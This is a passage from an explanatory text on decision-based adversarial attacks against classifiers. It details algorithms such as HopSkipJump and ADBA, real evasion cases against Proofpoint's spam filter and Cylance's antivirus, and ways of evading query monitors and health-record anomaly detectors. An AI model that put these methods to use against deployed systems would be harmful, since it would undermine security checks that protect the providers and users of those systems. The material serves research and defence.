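Suppose the lender's boundary were part of a circle, a² + b² = 4, with acceptance outside it. For an applicant at (1, 0.5), the distances to the boundary along the two axes are 0.936 and 1.232. Using their inverses to set the direction would raise a 1.3 times as much as b, but the nearest point on the circle lies in a direction of 2 to 1. Here the error makes the change needed to reach the boundary only about 1 percent longer. But an image classifier's boundary can bend in many directions at once, so a measurement made at one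 point may be of little use at another.

Measuring every axis would also take too many queries. Inception-v3 has 268,203 inputs, so at 8 queries each, a single round would take more than two million. Many would be wasted, because changing one pixel value, even across its full range, often leaves the label unchanged.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that earlier label-only methods worked only for linear classifiers and for those in which one class forms a convex region, without dents. Their attack starts with an image that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it more like the original, whereas a score-based attack starts with the original and changes it until the label changes. Because the attacker always has a wrongly labelled image, researchers often report how far it is from the original after a given number of queries, instead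 of a success rate.

### A random walk along the boundary

Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel and colleagues, can start an untargeted search from random noise. A targeted search starts from any image that the model already assigns to the wanted class. To get a picture of a cat that the model labels "Dalmatian", the attacker starts from a picture of a Dalmatian.

Each round uses up to two queries. The attacker first uses a random pattern to move the image sideways, keeping it the same distance from the original, and queries the result. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the image a small step towards the original and queries again. If the label is still wrong after that step, the new image replaces the old one. If either query returns the correct label, the attacker discards the new image and draws another pattern.

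The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the walk. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over the length of one move, so the attacker makes the moves shorter. The step towards the original shrinks as the image gets closer, and the search has converged when that step is almost zero.

Brendel and colleagues compared the method with white-box attacks on 250 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per input number was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for their method, 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for a white-box attack called DeepFool, and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. An attacker with only labels could therefore get about as close to the original image as one who could see the whole network, but full convergence took an average of 1.2 million queries per image. A good disguise took far fewer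 queries, and in their cat example the Dalmatian was no longer visible after about 10,000.

Boundary Attack also worked on networks with defensive distillation, a training method that masks the gradient by pushing the scores very close to 0 and 1. A simple white-box attack failed on these networks, but Boundary Attack doesn't use the gradient. On handwritten digits, it needed a change almost the same size as on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the median squared change rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the change itself was about 50 percent larger. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar and conclude that distillation adds no significant robustness.

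Each query in this walk returns the label of one candidate image. When the candidate fails, the attacker learns that the move was bad but does not use the answer to choose a better one. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr tested Boundary Attack in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) and found that 84 percent of its queries returned the label that the attacker was trying to escape.

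### Estimating a direction from yes and no

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a use for the failures. If a random move from a boundary point leads back to the original label, the opposite move probably leads away from it. Averaging many such answers gives the direction in which the wrong label lies. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the method to classifiers whose answers vary at random, describes this direction as the boundary's normal vector, the one at right angles to the surface. The estimate at a boundary point x is

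ĝ = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where the B patterns u_b are random directions of length 1, δ is the size of the test move, and φ is +1 if the query gets a label the attacker wants and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the applicant has found the boundary point (1.5, 1) in the lender's model and tries small moves in three directions. The move along (0.6, −0.8) gets "accept", while the moves along (−0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8) get "reject". Reversing the two rejected directions and averaging all three gives (0.667, 0.2), which is within 10 degrees of the true direction, (2, 1). Three labels reveal the direction almost as well as three scores, although the applicant first had to find the boundary.

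A round of HopSkipJump has three parts:

1. Binary search between the current wrongly labelled image and the original finds a point close to the boundary.
2. A batch of random test moves gives an estimate of the normal. The batch has 100 moves in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number.
3. The attacker moves along the estimate, away from the original label. The first trial step equals the distance to the original divided by the square root of the round number, and the attacker halves it until the result has the wrong label.

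The next binary search pulls the image back towards the original. The image ends up closer than before because the attacker has gone around the part of the boundary that blocked the previous search. When the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, no small move along the boundary shortens the distance, so the search has reached a local optimum. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the steps converge to such a point if the attacker knows the true normal, the model has two classes, and the boundary is smooth.

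The test moves have to be large compared with the error left by the binary search. If the image is too far inside the wrong-label region, every test move gets the same answer and the attacker learns nothing. In d dimensions, a random move of length δ typically shifts the image only about δ/√d toward or away from the boundary, so the ℓ2 version of the attack sets δ to √d times the tolerance of the binary search. The attack also subtracts the average answer from each φ before adding them up, which makes the estimate less noisy when one answer is more common than the other.

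They compared the method with Boundary Attack and with OPT, an attack that searches over directions, on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network. These are the median ℓ2 distances from the original image:

| Goal and number of queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted, 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| Untargeted, 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
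| Targeted, 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| Targeted, 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| Targeted, 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

The images have 150,528 input numbers, so a distance of 0.84 is about half a brightness level per number on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A distance of 71.99 is about 47 levels per number, which is easily visible. The targeted attack was still improving at 25,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that its arbitrary starting image may also trap the search near a poor local optimum.

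### What one yes or no is worth

A label seems to contain much less information than a score with sixteen decimal places. For estimating a direction, however, the loss is surprisingly small. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculated it for q test directions at right angles to one another, when the attacker knows only whether each one helps. The average squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

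[1 + (2/π)(q − 1)] / d

With exact slopes, the squared cosine would be q/d, as in the earlier estimate for NES. For 100 directions and 150,528 inputs, the typical cosine is 0.021 with yes-or-no answers and 0.026 with exact slopes. A label-only attacker can make up the difference by testing about 57 percent more directions. The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues used two score queries per direction, while a test at the boundary takes one label query. Once the label-only attacker is at the boundary, the two methods therefore need about the same number of queries for an equally accurate estimate.

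The calculation assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around the test point. It also leaves out the queries that bring the image back to the boundary after each step, but these are a small part of the total. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, HopSkipJump's ℓ2 version used only 7 percent of its queries to measure distances. The starting point is probably a bigger handicap for the label-only attacker. A score-based attacker starts at the original image and can stop at the first success within the budget, while a label-only attacker usually starts far from the original and has to remove most of the difference.

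### Searching for the shortest direction

An attacker can also treat the distance to the boundary as a kind of score. For any direction θ from the original image x, let

f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a label the attacker wants

In the lender's model, f is 0.5 for the direction (1, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and 0.447 for (2, 1). Unlike the label, f changes gradually as the direction changes, so the attacker can reduce it with the methods from score-based attacks. (Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute for the missing score out of labels.) However, finding each exact value of f takes a whole binary search.

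In each round of OPT, an attack from 2018, the attacker measures f for the current direction and for several slightly different ones, and uses the differences to estimate the gradient of f. The attacker then tries increasingly large steps along it, measuring f again each time. Each query gives one binary digit of a distance, so learning one slope takes as many queries as the distance has digits.

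Sign-OPT, from 2019, replaces most of these measurements with a one-query test of whether a new direction is better than the current one. Suppose the applicant's current direction is (1, 0), with the boundary 0.5 away. To test the direction (2, 1), the applicant queries the point 0.5 away along it, which is about (1.447, 1.224). The lender accepts, so the boundary is closer than 0.5 in that direction. For (2, −1), the corresponding point is (1.447, 0.776) and the lender rejects it, so that direction is worse. Each test gives the sign of a slope but not its size. Debenedetti and colleagues regard the method as very similar to HopSkipJump.

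RayS, from 2020, does not use gradients. It is an untargeted attack for ℓ∞ budgets, where the attacker can move every pixel value by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. The attacker reverses the signs in a block of the image and uses one query to check whether the boundary is now closer. If it is, a binary search measures the new distance. If not, the attacker restores the signs and tries the next block. The blocks get smaller over time. For the applicant, raising both figures reaches the boundary at a distance of one third. Reversing the sign for b at that distance gives the point (1.333, 0.667), which the lender rejects, so a single query rules out that combination of signs.

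Debenedetti and colleagues counted how these attacks divided their queries between measuring distances and testing single points, in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50:

| Attack | How the attacker chooses a new direction | Queries spent on measuring distances |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | random move, kept or dropped after single tests | 0% |
| OPT | a distance for each of many random directions | 98% |
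| Sign-OPT | one yes or no for each of many random directions | 23% |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | one yes or no for each of many random directions | 7% |
| RayS | one yes or no for each reversed block | 64% |

### Comparing two directions in about four queries

RayS still spends most of its queries on binary searches, at about 10 for each distance. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, AAAI 2025) argues that the attacker doesn't need these distances, only the better of two directions. The attacker reverses two different blocks of the current direction to get two candidates, then tries both at the current best distance. If neither gets a wrong label, the attacker keeps the current direction. Otherwise, the attacker tests both candidates at the same trial distance, shortening it if both get a wrong label and lengthening it if neither does. When only one gets a wrong label, its boundary is closer, so the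 attacker chooses that direction.

The trial distance determines how many queries the attacker needs to separate two candidates. If each candidate succeeds with probability a, exactly one of them succeeds with probability 2a(1 − a). This is highest at a = 1/2, where half of all trials separate the candidates, so the attacker needs two trials on average, or four queries. The best trial distance is therefore the median of the likely boundary distances. On the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted, this median is roughly three-quarters of the current best distance, well above the midpoint.

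The four-query result assumes that the two distances are independent. In tests on six ImageNet networks, the median version, ADBA-md, averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round. The average is probably below four because a round ends after two queries when neither candidate beats the current direction. ADBA-md needs up to 18 percent more rounds than the version that always uses the midpoint, because it accepts rougher distances, but its rounds are short enough that it uses fewer queries in total.

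With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries against ResNet-50, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.5 percent of images and averaged 686 queries, while RayS succeeded on 98.8 percent and averaged 1,244. Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 73 queries against a ResNet-50 with the same ℓ∞ budget in its own paper. The image samples and possibly the network weights differed, so the ninefold gap between ADBA-md and Square Attack is only a rough measure of how much scores help an attacker.

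ADBA's apparent advantage over HopSkipJump is less reliable than its advantage over RayS, because only the HopSkipJump result conflicts with another paper's. Wang and colleagues report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7 percent of images against ResNet-50. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so well over half of the attacks should have met a budget of 0.05. Differences in software, settings or network weights may explain the gap.

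### Adding momentum

In a December 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues kept the sign tests but changed how the attacker uses them. In Sign-OPT, each step follows the latest estimate of the gradient. In their method, ARS-OPT, the attacker also keeps a momentum direction, which accumulates earlier estimates. In each round, the attacker mixes the current direction with the momentum to get a "lookahead" direction and runs the sign tests there. The attacker then measures the slope along the combined result of the tests and uses it to update both the current direction and the momentum.

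For an idealised version of the algorithm, Xu and colleagues prove that the gap to the shortest distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that f is smooth and convex, so it has no local low points where the search could get stuck. With a neural network, f is not guaranteed to meet these conditions, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

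They attacked an Inception-v4 network with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump from 2020 that draws its test moves from a smaller set of patterns, and PARS-OPT adds gradients from surrogate models to ARS-OPT:

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
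| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT on a coarse grid | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| PARS-OPT with two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

Momentum alone shortened the targeted changes by 22 percent. In untargeted attacks, it helped at 2,000 queries, but ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. Momentum helped more against CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, where the mean untargeted distance after 10,000 queries was 24.02 with ARS-OPT and 35.71 with Sign-OPT.

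The coarse grid helped more than momentum on Inception-v4. It cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 9,408, much as the grid in *ZOO* did for score-based attacks. Surrogates help most when the attacker has few queries.

### Results that change with the network

Most of these methods rely on assumptions about the shape of the boundary, and how they rank against each other depends on that shape. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos tried to reduce this dependence with an evolutionary search called DACES. The attacker samples 23 candidate changes at a time from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them from smallest to largest with a heavy penalty for any that don't change the label, and shifts the distribution towards the best.

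Two additions reduce the number of queries this search needs. First, the search starts around the original image and widens the distribution until a candidate gets a wrong label, so the first successful change to the image is already fairly small. Second, the attacker queries only the candidate closest to the original until it fails to change the label, then queries about 30 percent of the group, and queries the whole group only near the boundary. This allows 80 percent more generations for the same number of queries.

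Duwe and colleagues scored each attack by the size of its changes to the images over a run of up to 30,000 queries, so lower scores are better. On seven ImageNet networks, DACES had the best average, 146,325, compared with 186,050 for HopSkipJump. In their abstract, they also claim the best average on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but their results put DACES third there with 40,819. HopSkipJump scored 36,100, and CGBA, which searches along a semicircle between the original and a boundary point, scored 32,021.

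CGBA's ranking also depends heavily on the network. It had the best score on VGG-16 and on a vision transformer, where its 103,177 was less than half of DACES's 214,425. On ResNet-101 it had the worst, 435,364 against 114,174. When Duwe and colleagues took the best result from any of five attacks for each ImageNet picture, the average ℓ2 distance was 1.44, and without DACES it rose to 2.26. A network that resists one label-only attack well may therefore be much weaker against another.

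## Has this worked against services in use?

Most of the experiments described so far used networks on the researchers' own computers, where nobody limited the queries or watched for a search. There is less evidence from services in use, and it mixes tests by security researchers with actual crimes. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American research organisation MITRE keeps up to date, labels its cases as exercises or incidents, but an incident isn't always a crime. In one 2020 incident, a researcher found that anyone could register for access to the source code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. An outsider could have used the code and data to attack the model, but MITRE describes no such attack.

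### Skiers labelled "dog"

In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues attacked the general image labeller in Google Cloud Vision, which returned short lists of labels with scores that did not add up to 1. They had no full list of the labels the service could return. Their test image was a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing", "ski" and related terms. They arbitrarily chose "dog" as the target label.

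The service's list of labels for the original photograph did not include "dog", so an attacker who started there would have had no score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of a dog and gradually turned it into the picture of the skiers, keeping "dog" on the list throughout. The final image looks like the skiers, and no pixel value differs from the original by more than 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. The service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91 percent.

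The same answer still included correct labels for the scenery, with "snow" at 84 percent, "arctic" at 70 and "winter" at 67, but it had no label for skiing. The harm from such an error depends on how a customer uses the list of labels. A program that acts on the top label would file the picture under dogs, while one that looks for "snow" anywhere on the list would still find the picture.

One image is enough to prove that a targeted attack on a large commercial service can succeed despite a short list, odd scores and an unknown set of labels. It cannot give a success rate, and Ilyas and colleagues do not report how many queries it took. They also allowed twice the perturbation budget of their laboratory tests (0.1 instead of 0.05), so the 99.2 percent success rate from those tests is weak evidence of how often the attack would have worked on Google's service, even in 2018.

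Other researchers had already fooled commercial systems, but under easier conditions or with less success. Papernot and colleagues attacked models hosted by Google, Amazon and MetaMind. They used a different Google product, which learns from the customer's own data, and trained it themselves on small datasets such as handwritten digits. Any wrong label counted as success. Liu and colleagues (2017) built adversarial examples on their own networks, without querying the service they were targeting, and then tried them on Clarifai's image service. Only 18 percent of their targeted examples worked. Debenedetti and colleagues later tested label-only attacks on a commercial image filter.

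### Spam scores in email headers

In 2019, researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint's Email Protection, a spam filter for companies, wrote its model's scores into email headers. Headers contain technical information that most mail programs hide from the reader. The score the researchers used usually ranged from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. Anyone who received such a header could see how suspicious the filter had rated the message, not just whether it had let the message through.

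According to MITRE, the researchers sent many emails through the system, collected the scores and trained a neural network to reproduce them. They studied this copy to learn what made a message score well, then wrote malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. In the NIST taxonomy's terms, they combined model extraction with a transfer attack. They used the queries to build the copy and searched for a better message on their own computers.

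The US National Vulnerability Database lists this case in *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), which covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019. According to the entry, an attacker can use the scores to build a copy of the model, then use the copy to write emails that score better. The database treats this as a vulnerability even though the attacker doesn't break into any system.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the researchers achieved. The company acknowledged that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection, but said the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam. The model behind it had no part in detecting viruses. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so Proofpoint argued that nobody could copy it by collecting scores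 in bulk. MITRE, however, says the researchers bypassed the live system. Neither account includes a success rate, and a better score on one component doesn't show how many messages would have reached an inbox.

Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low", on the standard severity scale. That rating reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, but Vassilev and colleagues classify evasion as a violation of integrity.

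Proofpoint left it to its customers to fix the problem by changing their settings. It recommended that they reject mail to non-existent addresses immediately, because a delivery-failure notice from another mail server could carry the scores back to the sender. Customers could also choose to stop adding the header altogether. Proofpoint said this would not make the filter less effective, since customers mainly used the header to see scoring results in other systems.

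### Malicious files that passed as harmless

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that uses a neural network to classify program files as malicious or benign. In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security company, published a way to make malicious files pass as benign. In its post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Skylight says it analysed the product's engine and model and found a bias towards a particular video game. An attacker could exploit the bias by adding certain text strings to a file, without rewriting the malware.

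Skylight could examine the software itself, so its success is weak evidence that an outsider with only query access could have done the same. It is better evidence of how little a malicious file may need to change. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* reports that the bypass worked on over 83 percent of 384 malicious files. Cylance's internal tests gave 50 percent. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives both rates, rounding Skylight's to about 85 percent. It adds that the attacker's effort would be low at either rate.

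Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July, the day Skylight made it public, and released a patch on 21 July. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, described three changes:

- The parser, the component that extracts features from a file, now checks for signs that someone has manipulated them.
- The model now detects when certain features have a disproportionate influence on the result.
- The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

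BlackBerry also rejected Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass", saying that it defeated one component in certain circumstances. BlackBerry reported in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that it had asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to check the fix. Skylight added to its post that the method still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to verify the fix for the business edition.

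The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar tricks harder to find. It doubted that the patch would do more, because the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes, and acknowledged it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder.

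### Searching on a copy

Several other exercises in MITRE's catalogue followed the same course as the Proofpoint case, in which the researchers did most of their trial and error on a substitute model:

| Target | What the researchers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky's malware detector | its verdict on each file in a collection | most of the altered files evaded the real detector |
| Google Translate and Systran Translate | the translations | wrong words, vulgar output and missing sentences on the live websites |
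| A commercial face-identification service | its answers, through a valid account | a printed pattern made the service choose the wrong identity |
| Palo Alto Networks' detector of malware traffic | a published paper and data similar to the company's own | the altered traffic evaded the substitute |

Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks were testing their own products, so their researchers knew more than an outsider would. The Kaspersky team also reverse-engineered the software that extracts features on the user's computer, and learned which properties of a file the detector used. But they trained their copy on verdicts that were labels without scores.

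In one exercise, a red team (a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission) also used queries to search directly for an image that the model would misread. It built an automated system that kept altering an image, in ways people could not see, until the model got it wrong. The team sent its queries to a publicly available version of the model.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) compared four of MITRE's cases, including Proofpoint and Kaspersky, and found a common pattern. The attacker finds a source of answers with no query limit, then either attacks the model directly or trains a copy and hopes that attacks on the copy will also work on the original. The provider sees the queries used to train the copy but not the failed attempts that follow. However, attacks developed on a copy may not transfer. When Liu and colleagues tried this against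 Clarifai, more than four in five targeted examples failed on the real service.

### Programs, forms and sentences

A malicious program must still run and do its harm after the attacker has changed it, but the change doesn't have to be invisible. The attacker can add a great deal of material as long as the program ignores it, so the usual perturbation budget doesn't fit malware. The Cylance result shows how much this freedom can help an attacker when a model's output depends on material that has no effect on what the program does. Weilin Xu and colleagues had attacked classifiers of PDF documents in a similar way in 2016. In Ilyas and colleagues' summary of that work, the attacker starts with a malicious PDF and repeatedly mutates it, selecting variants until one passes as benign and is still malicious.

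A loan applicant is more restricted, and their distance from acceptance depends on which figures they can change. In the lender's model from earlier, a is income and b is length of employment. The shortest route to acceptance from (1, 1) has a length of 0.447 and raises both. An applicant who can earn more but can't lengthen their employment has to raise a by 0.5, which is only slightly further. An applicant whose income is fixed has to raise b by 1, more than twice the shortest distance.

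These restrictions apply to the application the lender finally approves, but not necessarily to the queries. If the lender offers an online calculator that accepts any figures, an applicant can enter false ones to locate the boundary and then look for a truthful change that crosses it. An applicant who must submit a signed form for each query would commit fraud with every false query.

In *How to Cover Up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (2023), Xiaojun Xu and colleagues studied a model meant to flag hospital staff who open patients' files without good reason. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who wants to open one file unnoticed. They cannot edit the access log, which averages 82,498 entries a week, and can only add to it by opening other files as cover. The attack succeeds only if the model flags neither the target access nor the covering ones.

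In this white-box attack, an attacker who could also see the whole log hid the target access in 77 percent of cases and the covering accesses in 100 percent. With only part of the log, Eykholt and colleagues report, the rates fell to 70 percent for the target access and 25 percent for the covering accesses. Three out of four covering accesses would then raise an alarm, so an attacker could hide the target access and still be detected. Attacks on photographs don't have this difficulty.

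Altered text must keep its meaning, and no simple distance measures whether it does. Lowd and Meek's count of changed words, for example, doesn't show whether the advertisement would still sell anything. The translation exercise avoided part of this problem because the attackers wanted bad output and had nothing to advertise, but MITRE's summary gives no success rate for it.

### What offenders did

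Fraudsters have obtained large sums by deceiving automated checks with cruder methods than query attacks. MITRE describes two people in China who deceived the face-recognition check of Shanghai's tax office from 2018 onwards, using lifelike faces made from high-definition photographs with a deepfake app. They set up a shell company, issued false tax invoices and collected $77 million. In California, a man applied for unemployment benefits with stolen identities and forged driving licences that showed him in various wigs. ID.me, which checked applicants' identities for the state, matched his selfies to the licences. The state approved dozens of at least 180 false claims, and he received at least $3.4 million.

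Nothing in these accounts suggests that either fraud involved a search for a decision boundary. The California check was even correct that the selfie and the licence showed the same man. Eykholt and colleagues call the Shanghai case closer to brute force, because the offenders could apparently submit faces to the app unlimited times without penalty. The main similarity between these frauds and a query attack is that the offenders could try repeatedly with little penalty.

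Phishing sites imitate banks or shops to collect passwords, and security companies use image classifiers to detect these sites. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial inputs in the records of a commercial phishing detector. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the study found small traces of such inputs, but none came from a published attack method. The attackers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words.

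This result is strong evidence about the offenders in the detector's records, but weaker evidence about more skilled ones, because a page that fooled the detector completely could look like ordinary traffic. It also doesn't rule out that offenders sometimes used the detector's decisions. Someone who changes a logo, sees that the page is still online and reuses the change is learning from those decisions, although very inefficiently.

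Apruzzese and colleagues also described how Facebook detects spam. Facebook applies machine learning late, after a long series of other defences against automation, improper access and malicious activity. A spammer searching for the final classifier's decision boundary first has to get many messages through all of these defences, which may partly explain why simple tricks are more common.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

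Eykholt and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers have been too generous to attackers and too strict with defenders. They trace this to a 2018 paper in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that most proposed defences against adversarial examples relied on gradient masking, which attackers could get past with little effort. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner urged researchers to test every defence against an attacker who knows how it works and can query the model freely. Eykholt and colleagues think this became the standard for all work in the field, so that a defence has to protect an isolated model almost perfectly, while someone proposing an attack need not explain how anyone would get access to the model.

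The hospital study is their main example. They ask how a nurse would obtain the detection model, which the IT department would normally run, and how the nurse would hide the queries needed to study it. They estimate how much of the log a clinician could know. A doctor sees about 20 patients a day and so would observe about 140 accesses in a week, while 30 percent of the log is nearly 25,000 entries. That figure of 140 is probably too low, since treating one patient can involve opening several files and the attacker can also watch colleagues, but even ten times as many would be less than 2 percent of the log. A member of the IT staff could see the whole log, but could also bypass the detector without an adversarial example.

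Eykholt and colleagues also argue that the search itself is easy to notice. They compare it to guessing a password, which usually gets the account locked after a few failures. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, Square Attack needed an average of 63 queries to fool an ordinary network and 72 to fool one trained to resist adversarial examples. A simple monitor that compared each of the attacker's inputs with the previous 50 caught the attacker before the first success in 76 of 100 trials on the ordinary network and 87 of 100 on the other. They acknowledge that an attacker who expects such a monitor can evade it, but this takes extra queries and the attacker may guess the monitor's settings wrongly.

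They also counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only 4 on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. This fits their account of reviewers who distrust every defence. But without the number of submissions, we can't rule out that fewer people wrote about defences or that the defences were worse.

People usually justify the strict standard by saying that an attacker needs only one attack to succeed, so a defence has to work against all of them. Eykholt and colleagues reply that this ignores the constraints on real attackers. Each position is reasonable for some systems. When a model runs inside a hospital or company network and reports only to the security staff, an outsider gets no direct answers, so an attack paper that assumes the attacker can query the model freely leaves out the hardest step. A public image labeller has to answer its customers, and Eykholt and colleagues accept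 that it is fair to assume query access there. They also accept that monitoring may not stop someone who trains a copy with ordinary-looking queries, which is roughly what happened to Proofpoint.

After the Cylance case, the CERT Coordination Center advised developers to keep traditional detection methods alongside machine learning, reasoning that the models will remain vulnerable to manipulation. It also advised them to test their models with the attack software that researchers publish.

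## What is gained by hiding or rounding the scores?

Proofpoint dealt with its leaking spam scores by telling customers how to turn off the header that contained them. Other providers can return fewer scores, round them, or return only a label. Each of these measures takes information away from attackers, but also from customers who rely on it.

### One attack, three kinds of answer

In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an Inception-v3 network that returned a different kind of answer in each of three tests. They chose the target labels at random and kept the perturbation budget at 0.05 in ℓ∞. They used 1,000 images for each test with scores and 100 for the test with labels only.

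| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Queries per gradient estimate | Gradient estimates, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | 50 | 231 |
| Top label with its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 50 | 992 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 2,500 | 1,080 |

Hiding the scores did little to lower the attacks' success rate. The 90 percent success rate was measured on 100 images, which gives it a margin of error of about six points either way, so it may not differ from the 93.6 percent above it. But the attacks needed far more queries. The number rose by a factor of 4.3 when the attacker could see only the top score, and by a further factor of 54 when that score was hidden too.

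The last two columns follow from the attack's settings and show how the attack used the extra queries. They exclude queries that only check whether the target label still ranks first.

An attacker who sees only the top label's score has to start from a picture of the target class and work towards the original, as in the attack with the dog and the skiers. The attacker first allows large differences from the original (up to 0.5 per pixel value), then tightens the limit while using NES to raise the target label's score. If a step would stop the target label from being the top one, the attacker tries a smaller step. This search takes about four times as many steps as one that starts from the original, but each step uses the same number of queries.

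### Rebuilding the missing score

With labels only, the attacker follows the same route but has no score for NES to compare. Ilyas and colleagues replaced it with a measure of how well the wanted label survives small random changes to the image. If the service returns a ranked list of k labels, the proxy is

R(x) = k − (rank of the wanted label)

S(x) = average of R(x + δ) over many random changes δ

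where each number in δ lies between −μ and μ. On a list of five labels, first place is worth 4 points and fifth place 0. When the service returns a single label, the proxy amounts to the share of the altered copies that get the wanted label.

The share of randomly shifted applications that the lender's model accepts can stand in for a score. The point (1.5, 1) lies exactly on the boundary, and when both figures are shifted at random by up to 0.1, the model accepts half of the shifted applications. It accepts 60 percent when the starting point is (1.52, 1) and 55 percent when it is (1.5, 1.02). These gains of 10 and 5 percentage points are in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives the direction (2, 1) without any score.

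Measuring the share accurately takes many queries, however. An estimate from 50 copies has a standard error of about 7 points, so noise could easily hide the 5-point gain. The share also works as a proxy only near the boundary. At (1, 1), no shift of up to 0.1 changes the label, so every copy gets "reject" and the applicant learns nothing.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 altered copies to compute each value of the proxy. A gradient estimate that took 50 queries with scores therefore took 2,500 (50 × 50) with labels. The number of steps hardly changed, so almost all of the 54-fold increase in queries came from replacing each score with 50 labels.

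### How much of the gap is left

The figure of 2.7 million queries no longer reflects what label-only attacks need. HopSkipJump and its successors need only one label per direction, so they don't have to rebuild a score. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT on a coarse grid reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 7.38 after 20,000 queries, well below the 26 or so that an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 allows. The comparison is loose, because an ℓ2 attack may change a few pixels by much more than 0.05 and the mean hides the images on which the attack did badly. Even so, targeted label-only attacks now seem to need about a hundredth as many queries as before, roughly the number NES needed in 2018 with every score visible.

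Score-based attacks have also improved. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against them, reports that the best need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks need up to tens of thousands. These figures probably overstate what a provider gains by hiding scores when the attack is untargeted and the network is undefended. In roughly comparable tests on ResNet-50, the label-only ADBA-md needed about nine times as many queries as the score-based Square Attack.

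Both attacks averaged fewer than 1,000 queries because any wrong label counted as success. Targeted attacks, which require a specific wrong label, are harder. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) attributes this to the region belonging to a single class, which is usually narrower and more isolated. The paper takes a few hundred to a few thousand queries as a practical limit, and reports a targeted method that outperforms HopSkipJump and CGBA with fewer than 1,000. Hiding scores therefore protects a provider more against targeted attacks than against attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

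### Dropping the lower scores

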